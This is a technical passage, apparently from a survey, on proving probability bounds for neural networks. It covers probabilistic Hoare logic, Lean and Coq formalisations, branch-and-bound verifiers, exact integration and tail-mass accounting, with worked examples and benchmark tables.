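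In the satisfaction-based version, Φ and Ψ are formulas that are true or false of a whole probability distribution over states. *On the Relative Completeness of Satisfaction-based Probabilistic Hoare Logic With While Loop* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses formulas built from comparisons such as P(r = 2) ≤ 1/91. The probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some runs may never end, so P(true) is the probability of termination.

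The basic calculation uses what they call a preterm. For a command C and a probability P(A), the preterm is an expression whose value before C equals the value of P(A) afterwards. For the classifier loop, the preterm of P(r = 2) is P(r = 2) + P(r = 0)/91. The weakest condition that guarantees P(r = 2) ≤ 1/91 at the end is therefore

P(r = 2) + P(r = 0)/91 ≤ 1/91.

A program that starts with r = 0 satisfies it, because P(r = 0) = 1 and P(r = 2) = 0.

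The arithmetic is the same as before, but an expectation assigns one number to each starting state, while a satisfaction-based formula can compare several probabilities, as in P(r = 1) ≥ 90·P(r = 2), and combine such comparisons with "and" and "not". These formulas resemble ordinary specifications, so a reader can compare the theorem with the requirement directly.

Reasoning about whole distributions makes branches and loops harder to handle. At an "if" with condition B, part of the distribution goes each way, so the logic has to split every probability. P(A) becomes P(A ∧ B) on one branch and P(A ∧ ¬B) on the other. In a loop this happens on every pass, with some runs already finished while others continue. The preexpectation calculus avoids the problem because it considers one starting state at a time, which either satisfies B or doesn't.

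### Relative completeness

Relative completeness, the weaker guarantee that takes the truths of arithmetic as given, requires a sufficiently expressive assertion language. A proof about two consecutive programs needs an assertion that holds between them, and a proof about a loop needs an invariant. If the language can't express these, a true claim may have no proof.

Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2020), in *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs*, define a language that is rich enough for the preexpectation calculus. It starts from arithmetic expressions and allows five operations:

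- multiplying by a condition such as [r = 0];
- adding two expectations;
- multiplying an expectation by an arithmetic expression;
- taking the supremum (least upper bound) over all values of a variable;
- taking the infimum (greatest lower bound) over all values of a variable.

The last two serve as "there is" and "for all". They also allow irrational values. For instance, the supremum of [x·x < 2]·x over all rational x is √2. Some such feature is necessary because even a program that uses only fair coin flips can have an irrational probability of terminating.

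The theorem states that if f is in the language, so is wp[C](f), for every program C. Without loops, this follows from the table of rules, since each rule builds its result with operations in the language. For loops, the proof must describe sums over all finite runs. It encodes sequences of states as single numbers, so that a quantifier over numbers can range over runs, and it represents a real number by the rational numbers below it. A 2022 revision corrected technical problems in two of the proofs.

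The theorem provides an expression h for wp[C](f), so proving g ≤ wp[C](f) reduces to proving g ≤ h. No algorithm can decide all such inequalities, because they include the difficult statements of arithmetic. But every true upper bound on a loop has an invariant in the language, namely the loop's exact preexpectation, so a search for an invariant never fails because the language cannot express one.

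The programs in this theorem have variables with rational values and make random choices with rational probabilities, so they cannot represent normally distributed sensor noise directly. The proof can account for such noise only through a number, such as the 0.01 in the example, that another method has to establish.

Earlier researchers had proved completeness for satisfaction-based logic only for programs without loops. Sun and colleagues claim to have extended the result to loops, but this needs checking because their formula for the preterm of a loop is wrong as printed. For example, the loop "while X = 0 do X := 1" always ends, so if X is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, the preterm of P(true) should be 1. The printed formula multiplies by the probability of each group of states twice, giving 1/2·1/2 + 1/2·1/2 = 1/2. Removing the extra factor gives the correct value, so the mistake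 looks repairable.

A second difficulty is that the preterm of a loop is an infinite sum, but their grammar for expressions allows only finite sums. They say that in practice they treat preterms as semantic objects. Relative completeness in the usual sense requires an expression in the language, and Batz and colleagues devote most of their work to constructing one for loops.

### What proof assistants have checked

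A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. People write the definitions and the proof, and a small core of the program accepts or rejects each step. Coq and Lean are two widely used proof assistants.

A machine-checked version of the classifier example would have three parts. The first is a proof that the rules of the calculus are sound, which has to be done only once. Sun and colleagues report that Robert Rand and Steve Zdancewic verified their own probabilistic Hoare logic in Coq. The second part is the invariant, which reduces to the inequality 90w ≤ c and is easy to check. The third is the evidence that the classifier satisfies this inequality.

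The proof assistant can take the third part as a hypothesis, but the theorem then establishes the bound only if that hypothesis is true. If a network verifier records the cells it used and the bound it found on each, the proof assistant can repeat the arithmetic and replace the hypothesis with a proof. If the evidence is a statistical certificate with 95% confidence, the final bound of 1/91 also has 95% confidence, however rigorous the rest of the proof is.

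Published work on learning itself has focused on generalisation bounds, which limit the difference between a model's average error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same distribution. These bounds are probabilistic specifications whose probability is over the random choice of training data.

In 2019, Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart built MLCert, a Coq system that contains a proof of a probability bound for neural networks. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) write in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* that the proof assumes the parameters come from a finite set, which they consider too restrictive for present-day theory. The assumption is less limiting for a single deployed network, because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits.

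The larger problem with finite sets is that the simplest bounds are loose. For N possible networks and n independent samples, the standard argument bounds the chance of a large error gap for each network and adds the N bounds. At 95% confidence, this limits the gap to √((ln N + 3)/(2n)). A network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has N = 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, so guaranteeing a gap of at most five percentage points this way requires about 2.2 million samples.

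The Lean proof by Sonoda and colleagues replaces the number of networks with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Each sample is given a random sign, +1 or −1. The complexity is the highest correlation with the signs that any function in the class achieves, averaged over all choices of signs. A class that can match any pattern of signs has high complexity, and its training error is a poor guide to its error on new data.

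The theorem concerns the largest gap, over all functions in the class, between the average on n samples and the true mean. If R is the Rademacher complexity and every function has values between −b and b, then

P(largest gap ≥ 2R + ε) ≤ exp(−ε²n/(2b²)).

The Lean proof follows the textbook argument:

1. It compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample from the same distribution. Swapping corresponding points of the two samples doesn't change their joint distribution, which brings in the random signs and shows that the expected gap is at most 2R.
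2. It shows that replacing one sample point changes the largest gap by at most 2b/n.
3. It applies McDiarmid's inequality, which says that a quantity with such limited dependence on each sample rarely strays far from its mean. Lean checks the proof of this inequality too.

The bound holds for every function in the class, including whichever one training selects, so the proof needs no assumption about the training algorithm.

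The theorem assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution and that the functions are measurable and share a bound b. The functions must also form a countable set or depend continuously on parameters from a space with a countable dense subset. Otherwise, the largest gap might not have a well-defined probability. Textbook proofs often leave this condition implicit. Networks with real-valued weights meet it if their output depends continuously on the weights, because the rational weights form a countable dense subset.

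Applying the theorem to a neural network still requires a bound on R for that type of network. The applications worked out in Lean are linear predictors with limits on the size of their weights. The development also includes Dudley's entropy integral, a general way to bound R by counting the functions needed to approximate the whole class.

The guarantee is too weak for the classifier example unless there is a lot of data. With b = 1, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.024, already more than twice the permitted error rate of 0.01. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 60,000 samples, before adding 2R. For a fixed classifier and fresh test data, 299 tests without an error are enough to support the same 0.01 limit, because the bound has to cover only one function.

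Lean also cannot check that the samples were independent. If the 60,000 images are frames from a few hundred videos, neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the theorem doesn't apply to them, even though its proof is correct.

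## Computing the probability over a bounded input region

The proof about the retry loop assumed a value for the classifier's probability of a wrong answer. A network verifier can supply such a value with certainty if the inputs lie in a bounded region. It divides the region into cells, proves bounds on the network's output for each cell, and adds up the cells' probabilities. How well this works depends on how tight the bounds are and where the verifier divides the region.

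### Bounding the output on one cell

For the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2), interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −6 on [0, 5], far below the true minimum of −1. Linear bound propagation is usually tighter because it bounds each unit with linear functions of the input instead of constants.

Suppose the value z that enters a ReLU unit lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the unit outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero, so neither case needs an approximation. If l < 0 < u, the graph bends somewhere inside the range, and two lines enclose it:

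αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The method substitutes such lines into the network, working back from the output, until it has a weighted sum of the inputs that lies below f everywhere on the cell. Because the cell is a box, the sum's smallest value is at a corner and is easy to find.

On [0, 5], the first unit outputs x. The second unit's input ranges from −2 to 3, so its upper line is 3x/5. Together they give f(x) ≥ x − 6x/5 = −x/5, which is at least −1. This bound equals the true minimum and required no splitting.

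The result is worse on [−4, 4], where both units can switch and the lower line for the first unit can have any slope α. The lower bound on f is −4 with α = 0 or α = 1, no better than interval arithmetic, and −2 with α = 1/2, while the true minimum is 0. CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, sets the slopes by a fixed rule, and its successor α-CROWN optimises them. Even the best slopes leave a gap between the bound and the true minimum here, and the remedy is to cut the cell.

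### Branch and bound for a probability

Boetius and colleagues call their verifier PV. It starts with the whole input region as a single cell, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, and then repeats four steps:

1. Select the undecided cells that have the most probability.
2. Bound the network's output on each of them.
3. Add the probability of every cell that is certainly safe to the lower bound, and subtract the probability of every cell that is certainly unsafe from the upper bound.
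4. Cut each remaining cell in two.

The gap between the bounds always equals the undecided mass, which is the probability of the inputs for which the verifier has not yet proved or disproved the property. Both bounds are valid throughout the computation, so the user can stop at any time and use the current interval.

The running network is safe when f(x) ≥ −1, and x is standard normal. Here is the calculation on [−4, 4] with plain interval arithmetic, first cutting at 2 and then at 3:

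| Cell | Bounds on f | Verdict | Probability | Lower bound so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−4, 4] | −4 to 4 | undecided, cut at 2 | 0.99994 | 0 |
| [−4, 2] | 0 to 2 | safe | 0.97722 | 0.97722 |
| [2, 4] | −2 to 4 | undecided, cut at 3 | 0.02272 | 0.97722 |
| [2, 3] | 0 to 3 | safe | 0.02140 | 0.99862 |
| [3, 4] | −1 to 2 | safe | 0.00132 | 0.99994 |

Every cell is decided, but the upper bound is still 1. The remaining gap of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ between the bounds is the probability of inputs outside [−4, 4], so splitting the region further cannot reduce it.

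A program that always cuts in the middle would cut at 0, then 2, then 3, and end with four cells instead of three. With linear bounds, the cut at 0 would be enough.

Now suppose x is uniform on [0, 10], so that some cells are unsafe and the true probability of safety is 1/2. After a cut at 5, linear bounds prove [0, 5] safe, and the lower bound rises to 0.5. After a cut at 7.5, f is at most −3.5 on [7.5, 10], which proves that cell unsafe and lowers the upper bound to 0.75. The next two cuts lower the upper bound to 0.625 and then 0.5625. The undecided mass halves with each cut but never reaches zero, because the cell that begins at 5 always contains one safe point and many unsafe ones.

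Step 3 needs the probability of a box. If the inputs are independent, this is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. If they are correlated and normal, they can be written as Ax + μ for a matrix A, a vector μ and a standard normal x. The verifier then adds this linear map to the network as an extra first layer and splits the space of x instead. Mixtures of simple distributions also work, as do Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from conditional ones. If the permitted inputs form some other region with flat sides, PV encloses it in a box and computes a conditional probability.

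A specification that combines several probabilities needs one more round of interval arithmetic. For example, suppose the 0.8 rule applies to two groups of equal size. The probability of being disadvantaged and accepted lies between 0.19 and 0.21, and the probability of being advantaged and accepted lies between 0.22 and 0.24. The ratio of acceptance rates is then between 0.79 and 0.95, a range that includes values on both sides of 0.8, so these bounds don't show whether the rule holds. If further cutting narrows the two ranges to 0.195–0.205 and 0.225–0.235, the ratio is at least 0.82 and the rule holds.

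Always cutting a cell's longest side ensures that cells keep shrinking in every dimension, and the completeness proof relies on this. In practice, Boetius and colleagues got the best times by using interval arithmetic to estimate which cut would improve the bounds most. That rule can leave some input uncut forever, so their completeness theorem doesn't cover it. Using the longest side for every k-th cut restores the guarantee and slows the method only slightly.

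### What input splitting achieves

The standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for collision avoidance in crewless aircraft. Each has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. Boetius and colleagues bounded how often three of these networks violate a safety property when inputs are drawn uniformly, running on a desktop processor without a graphics card. The last column gives the exact violation rate from ProVe_SLR, a tool for counting violations, and the time its developers reported on faster hardware.

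| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

If the specification allows violations on up to 5% of inputs, ten seconds are enough to decide whether each of the three networks satisfies it. With a limit of 1.5%, the result for N₄,₃ is still undecided after an hour because the true violation rate, 1.43%, is so close to the limit.

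Boetius and colleagues also compared PV with ε-ProVe, which uses sampling to find an upper bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. In 13 of 36 cases, PV produced a sound bound that was tighter than ε-ProVe's and took less time to compute. In the other 23, PV's bound was looser or took longer, but the disadvantage was smaller than might be expected.

PV was much faster than earlier sound verifiers. On 125 robustness problems for one ACAS Xu network, with two of the five inputs perturbed, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with a reported 33 minutes for an older tool, SpaceScanner. On a fairness benchmark of toy problems, with two or three inputs and networks of one or two hidden units, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare, which pioneered the approach in 2017.

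The table also shows how the work grows with the number of inputs. Suppose there are n inputs and the cells have sides of length h. The boundary between safe and unsafe inputs has n − 1 dimensions, so it passes through roughly 1/hⁿ⁻¹ cells. Each has volume hⁿ, so the undecided mass is roughly proportional to h. Halving the undecided mass takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boundary cells. That factor is 16 for five inputs and 1 for one input, which is why each cut halved the undecided mass in the uniform example.

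By this estimate, 60 times as much work should shrink the gap for ACAS Xu by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the gaps for N₄,₃ and N₅,₈ both shrank by a factor of 2.6, but the gap for N₄,₉ shrank by a factor of 7.4. The estimate is therefore rough, but still useful for deciding whether another day of computing is worthwhile.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

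An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs. Cutting each of the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Worst-case verifiers avoid this by cutting on hidden units instead. One branch covers the case where the value entering a unit is negative, and the other covers the case where it is not. In each branch the unit is linear and needs no approximation.

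*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies this idea to probabilities. In the running network, the second unit switches at x = 2, so the first cut in the worked example was already a neuron split. The output is ReLU(x) for x < 2, which is never negative, and exactly 4 − x for x ≥ 2, so [−4, 4] needs no further splits.

Neuron splitting has a theoretical advantage over input splitting. A ReLU network has finitely many units, so after finitely many splits every branch is exactly linear and no undecided mass remains. The method can therefore decide whether the specification holds even when the probability exactly equals the threshold. The number of branches can reach 2ᵏ for k units that might switch, but it doesn't depend directly on the number of inputs.

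The hard part is now computing the probabilities, because each branch is a region bounded by many slanted planes, one for each split, rather than a box. The normal probability of such a region has no simple formula, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate each one from 100,000 random samples. The soundness theorem assumes exact probabilities, so their experiments produced statistical certificates, not sound bounds.

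The reported confidence is above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems settled. This is somewhat optimistic, because the program checks the result after every split and stops at the first success, while the confidence formula accounts for only the last check. The calculation also uses estimated variances in place of the true ones. A strict certificate would have to allow for all the checks, or draw fresh samples for the final set of branches.

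Their tests added small, normally distributed noise to a fixed input and checked whether the network kept a required property with probability at least 0.95. The table gives the share of problems settled within 120 seconds using the better of two strategies for choosing neurons. Several benchmarks come from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for network verifiers.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PV (splits inputs) | BaB-prob (splits neurons) |
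|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Cersyve, control tasks | 2–5 | 92% | 100% |
| SafeNLP, text classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST digits, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 23% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 3,072 | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

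Input splitting is competitive up to about five inputs but stops being so well before a hundred. On the MNIST network, PV settled 7 of 30 problems, with an average time of 92.01 seconds over all 30. The 23 timeouts of 120 seconds account for 92.00 seconds of that average, so PV settled the other seven almost immediately, and splitting the pixel ranges contributed almost nothing.

There are three reasons to read these figures with some caution. Both verifiers processed only four or eight branches at a time (even fewer on CIFAR-100), which may have put PV at a disadvantage, since it is built to handle many cells in parallel. PV also computed sound bounds, while the other verifier sampled. Finally, for the digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, the property required only that the correct label score higher than one other label chosen at random, whereas certifying the classification would require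 it to score higher than all nine others.

### Exact integration

For a ReLU network, one can also compute the probability directly instead of bounding it. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) encodes the network and the property as one logical formula about linear inequalities, and the input distribution as a weight function. Each consistent way of making the inequalities true or false defines a region with flat sides. Weighted model integration integrates the weight over each region and adds up the results.

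In the running example, x is uniform on [0, 10]. If only the first unit is active, x lies between 0 and 2, every such input is safe, and the integral is 0.2. If both units are active, safety requires 4 − x ≥ −1, so the safe inputs lie between 2 and 5 and the integral is 0.3. The integrals sum to 0.5, and no part of the input region is left undecided.

This approach is appealing because the same formula language covers random forests, comparisons between two models, and properties that involve two inputs at once. To check monotonicity, the method copies the network, gives the copy its own input, and computes how often a larger input gives a larger output. Morettin and colleagues tracked several such properties while training an income classifier with three inputs and two layers of eight units. It reached 90% accuracy, but one version still violated monotonicity in the hourly wage with probability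 of about 20% under uniform inputs. Another version, trained on data in which women earned less, became much less fair as its accuracy improved, although sex was not one of its inputs.

The number of regions grows with the number of units that can switch, and finding them all is a #P-hard counting problem. Integrating over each region also becomes harder as the input dimension grows, and properties involving two inputs double that dimension. Morettin and colleagues reduce the work of finding regions by using interval bounds to discard impossible activation patterns, and by stopping as soon as the running total exceeds the required threshold. They leave the difficulty of integration to future work.

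The integrals have exact formulas for piecewise polynomial densities but not for normal ones. If an engineer replaces a normal density with a polynomial approximation, the computed probability is exact for the approximation but gives no guarantee about the original.

Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, replace the approximation with guaranteed bounds. They bound the input density from below and above with two simple functions and integrate both. They also bound networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, between two ReLU networks whose outputs lie just below and just above the original's. The integrals then give lower and upper bounds on P(output ≤ y) at every y, and using finer pieces brings these bounds together.

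When the threshold is not yet fixed, it is useful to compute the probability as a function of the threshold. With x uniform on [0, 10], the output of the network in the running example is at most y with probability (6 + y)/10 for every y between −6 and 0. This formula covers the present requirement (y = −1) and any stricter or looser one in that range.

Kofnov and colleagues have so far run only small experiments, on three standard datasets with one to three random inputs. On the largest network they describe, with layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, the bounding curves were 0.013 apart on average. In the other experiments, the average distance ranged from 0.0001 to 0.076. Where the bounds were very tight, estimates from 100 million random samples often fell outside them. The theorem requires a bounded input region, so for normal noise the guarantee covers only inputs inside that region. The number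 of linear pieces can grow like the width of the network raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. This means up to about 3 million pieces for two inputs and three layers of 12 units, and up to about 10⁵¹ for an ACAS Xu network.

An earlier approach avoided both cells and integrals over pieces. In 2021 Berrada and colleagues introduced functional Lagrangians, which bound an expected value one layer at a time. Let x₀ be the input, xₖ the output of layer k, and ψ the quantity of interest at the last layer K. Choose any functions λ₀, …, λₖ₋₁ for the earlier layers and let the last one, λ_K, be ψ. Adding and subtracting them along the network gives

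E[ψ(x_K)] ≤ E[λ₀(x₀)] + the sum over all layers of max (λₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁) − λₖ(xₖ)).

Each maximum involves only one layer, so it is far easier to compute than a maximum over the whole network. If a layer is random, as with dropout, the method averages λₖ₊₁ over its randomness. Every choice of functions gives a correct bound. The best choice, in which λₖ(x) is the expected final result given that layer k outputs x, makes every maximum zero and the bound exact. But finding those functions is as hard as solving the original problem, so in practice the method optimises over simple functions, which gives a looser bound. Unlike the method that uses cells, this one has no built-in way to keep improving the result.

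### Finite input sets

When there are finitely many inputs, the simplest method is to run the network on each one and add up the probabilities of those it handles correctly. The result is exact apart from rounding, and the method works for any network that can be run.

Boetius and colleagues measured how many input variables this can handle in practice. Their benchmark, MiniACSIncome, uses US census data to test whether an income classifier treats men and women alike. The number of possible inputs grows from two with one variable to 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. Enumeration was faster than PV for up to three variables, but PV was faster beyond that because one bound can cover thousands of inputs at once. PV solved each case with up to seven variables in under 30 minutes but did not solve the eight-variable case within an hour.

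In the same benchmark, PV took about as long on networks with 10 hidden units as on networks with 10,000. The larger networks were no better at the task, so they may well have learned an equally simple boundary, and the result may not hold for problems that require a large network.

Understanding what a network does can reduce the number of inputs to check. The network f in the running example is constant up to 0, increases from 0 to 2, and decreases after 2. Given a proof of this, checking the endpoints −4 and 4, where f is 0, is enough to certify f ≥ −1 on any grid of points in [−4, 4].

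Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a network has learned. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short sequence and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. When inputs are drawn uniformly at random, accuracy is the probability of a correct answer, so each bound is a probabilistic specification.

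There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences of four integers from 0 to 63, which is still few enough to enumerate. A shorter proof uses the explanation that the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each possible maximum, the proof must then show that the other numbers cannot disturb the copying too much, which it can do by bounding their worst combined effect instead of listing every combination.

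Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, and more faithful explanations gave better bounds for the same proof length. The main obstacle was the part of the network that no explanation covered. Its weights look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the small errors they cause add up, even though they mostly cancel. This makes the method hard to scale, because larger models have more layers over which such errors can accumulate. For now, compact proofs have been demonstrated only on toy tasks, and enumeration or branch and bound remains the practical choice.

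### How failure shows

When a run fails, the undecided probability mass stays too large, but the tool rarely reports an error. How that mass changes over time usually reveals the cause.

If it levels off and no undecided cells remain inside the region, the rest of the probability lies outside, as with the 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ in the worked example, so the region has to be larger.

If it levels off while cells inside the region remain undecided however small they get, the output probably equals the threshold over a whole area. Boetius and colleagues suggest tightening the requirement slightly, from g ≥ 0 to g ≥ ε, but this can change the probability drastically. The network in the running example outputs exactly 0 for every x ≤ 0, so f ≥ 0 holds with probability 0.99997, but f ≥ 0.001 holds with probability of only about 0.5. Loosening the requirement to f ≥ −0.001 leaves the probability almost unchanged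 and is the better choice if the application can tolerate it.

The gap keeps shrinking, but more and more slowly, because of the input dimension. At the convergence rate for five inputs, reducing the gap for N₄,₃ from 0.63 to 0.1 percentage points would take about 6.3⁴ hours, or more than two months. ProVe_SLR found the exact rate in under nine hours, so at that point changing the method saves more time than buying a faster computer.

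With dozens of inputs or more, splitting the input region may not narrow the gap between the bounds at all, while the list of cells grows until memory runs out. Splitting on neurons is then worth trying, provided that few neurons can switch between active and inactive within the region. The verifier can count these neurons before it splits anything. Stronger noise lets more neurons switch, so a network that is easy to certify for faint noise can be infeasible to certify for noise a few times stronger.

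## Real-valued inputs without limits

A normal distribution gives some probability to every interval of real numbers, however far out, so no bounded region contains all possible inputs. A computation on a bounded box can still yield a certificate for the whole space if the probability outside the box is counted in the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

### Counting the tail mass

Suppose a verifier examines only a box B, and let τ be the tail mass, the probability that an input falls outside B. The verifier has no information about those inputs, so they could all be safe or all be unsafe. The width of the sound interval is therefore the undecided mass inside B plus τ.

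A program that rescales the distribution to give the box B probability 1 mistakenly drops the tail mass. It then computes the conditional probability of safety for inputs inside B. For the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) with the requirement f(x) ≥ −1, this conditional probability is exactly 1 on [−4, 4], but the lower bound for the whole line is only 1 − 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying a lower bound on the conditional probability by P(B), the probability of the box before rescaling, gives a valid lower bound for the whole line.

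With many inputs, each has its own chance of leaving the box. For 784 independent standard normal inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, the tail mass depends on the box's half-width as follows:

| Half-width | Tail mass, 1 input | Tail mass, 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8% |
| 5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

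For normally distributed inputs, a box that leaves a tail mass of 10⁻⁶ outside has a half-width of about 4.9 standard deviations for one input and 6.1 for 784, so it stays small even in high dimensions. Correlation between the inputs makes little difference, because the sum of the individual tail masses is an upper bound whether or not the inputs are independent. For noise with standard deviation 0.01 on each of 784 pixels, the box extends only 0.061 in each direction. If the 784 inputs had independent standard Cauchy distributions instead, the half-width for the same tail mass would be about 500 million.

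In high dimensions, a box that holds nearly all the probability also includes many points far from any likely input. Nearly all draws of 784 standard normals lie at a distance of about 28 from the origin, and a ball of radius 31.4 holds all but 10⁻⁶ of the probability. The corners of the box with half-width 6.1 are 171 from the origin. A unit that adds up all the inputs ranges over ±4,800 on this box and ±880 on the ball, although its standard deviation is only 28. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) therefore uses ellipsoids. If every input in an ellipsoid of probability p provably gives a safe output, the network is safe with probability at least p. The proof method needs a lot of computation, however, and it ran out of memory or time when Wang and Tsiotras tried it on their benchmarks.

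Rounding can also remove the tail. In single precision, the format that many verifiers use on graphics cards, the numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The probability of [−5.6, 5.6] under a standard normal differs from 1 by 2 × 10⁻⁸, so it rounds to 1 and the tail mass becomes zero. The complementary error function in numerical libraries avoids this by computing small tails directly.

The same accounting applies inside a network whose weights are random. If the weights are normally distributed, a layer's output is unbounded even when its input is bounded. Berrada and colleagues, whose method requires bounded layers, suggest relaxing this to bounds that hold with high probability. The gap must then include the probability that a layer leaves its bounds. Expected values need more care than probabilities, because a rare event can change another event's probability by at most its own probability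 but can change the mean of an unbounded quantity by any amount.

### Searching the box with probabilistic hulls

Once the box is large enough, most of the gap usually comes from undecided cells inside it. Li and colleagues try to reduce this undecided mass by cutting along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs instead of always halving cells. They call their cells, which are boxes aligned with the axes of the normal distribution, probabilistic hulls. The search repeats four steps:

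1. Take the undecided hull with the highest probability and run the network on random points from it. The points can come from the input distribution, from a uniform distribution, or from a mixture of the two.
2. If both safe and unsafe outputs occur, discard most of the points whose outputs are far from the safety threshold.
3. Fit a regression tree to the remaining points. The tree predicts the output by repeatedly cutting one input at a chosen value, so its leaves are smaller boxes.
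4. Use CROWN to prove each leaf safe or unsafe, and return the others to the undecided list.

The random points affect only where the cuts go. CROWN verifies every hull that counts toward a bound, so the resulting interval is sound and not just statistical.

The comparisons used the ACAS Xu networks, copies of those networks with tanh units, and a controller for landing a rocket. On the original ACAS Xu networks and the rocket controller, the main competitor was ProbStar, an earlier tool for ReLU networks. On the tanh networks, the main competitor was a basic branch and bound method that always halves the longest side. The table gives ranges over nine networks for each ACAS Xu benchmark and four cases for the rocket controller.

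| Benchmark | Inputs | Gap with hulls | Time (s) | Gap with competitor | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 0.015–0.076 | 47–386 | 0.046–0.120 | 145–747 |
| Rocket lander | 9 | 0.079–0.652 | 13–34 | 0.357–0.832 | 117–225 |
| ACAS Xu with tanh | 5 | 0.014–0.078 | 60–1,339 | 0.016–0.232 | 1,020–1,800 |

The hulls gave a narrower interval in every case. They were also faster, although ProbStar ran on a CPU and the hull method on a graphics card. The basic branch and bound exceeded two hours on all nine of the original ACAS Xu networks, but it is a weak version of branch and bound. Boetius and colleagues got their best times with a different cutting rule. Li and colleagues also chose their settings by testing 250 combinations on network 1-6, which then appears in the results.

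None of these intervals would be enough to verify a demanding specification. The best lower bound on ACAS Xu is 0.9847, and the gap of 0.65 between the bounds on the rocket lander gives almost no information about its safety. The method still performs poorly when the input dimension is high, and some hulls that barely touch the boundary need many cuts.

#### When the stopping rule is valid

Li and colleagues state that their algorithm stops with a gap below ε because it runs until the total probability of the undecided hulls is below ε. This holds if the search starts from the whole space. However, they suggest starting from a bounded set, and no hull contains the inputs outside that set. The final gap is then the undecided mass plus τ, which can exceed ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 10⁻⁵, the gap could be almost 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or eleven times ε.

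The interval remains sound. To get the promised width as well, the program should choose a box with τ < ε and stop once the undecided mass falls below ε − τ.

In the experiments, the tail made no practical difference because a looser stopping rule had a much larger effect. The search stopped once every undecided hull had probability at or below a threshold, which was 10⁻⁵ for the tanh networks. Thousands of such hulls can still have a large total probability. On tanh network 3-7 the gap was 0.0775, so at least 7,700 undecided hulls must have remained.

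### Cells with an infinite side

PV, the branch-and-bound verifier by Boetius and colleagues, can start with the whole input space instead of a box chosen in advance. It cuts an unbounded input at 0, and then cuts a range from a to infinity at 2a or at 1, whichever is larger. The outermost cuts on the positive side are therefore at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with matching cuts on the negative side.

Under a standard normal distribution, the probability beyond the last cut falls from 0.023 when the cut is at 2 to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at 4 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ at 8. Under a Cauchy distribution, doubling the cut only about halves this probability, and it takes 19 doublings from 1 to bring one tail below 10⁻⁶. The completeness proof covers both distributions because the tail probability of any distribution approaches zero as the cut moves outward.

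Sometimes the verifier can settle the outermost cell, leaving no tail mass. Interval arithmetic cannot do this for the running network on [8, ∞), because both ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 2) can be arbitrarily large there and the method gives no bound on their difference. Linear bounds succeed because both units are active throughout the cell, so f(x) = 4 − x, which is at most −4, and the whole cell is unsafe.

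Linear bounds also work when the input z of a ReLU unit ranges from some l < 0 to infinity, because the line z − l lies on or above ReLU(z) over that range. If z is unbounded in both directions, no line lies on or above the whole graph, so the verifier has to split the input region again.

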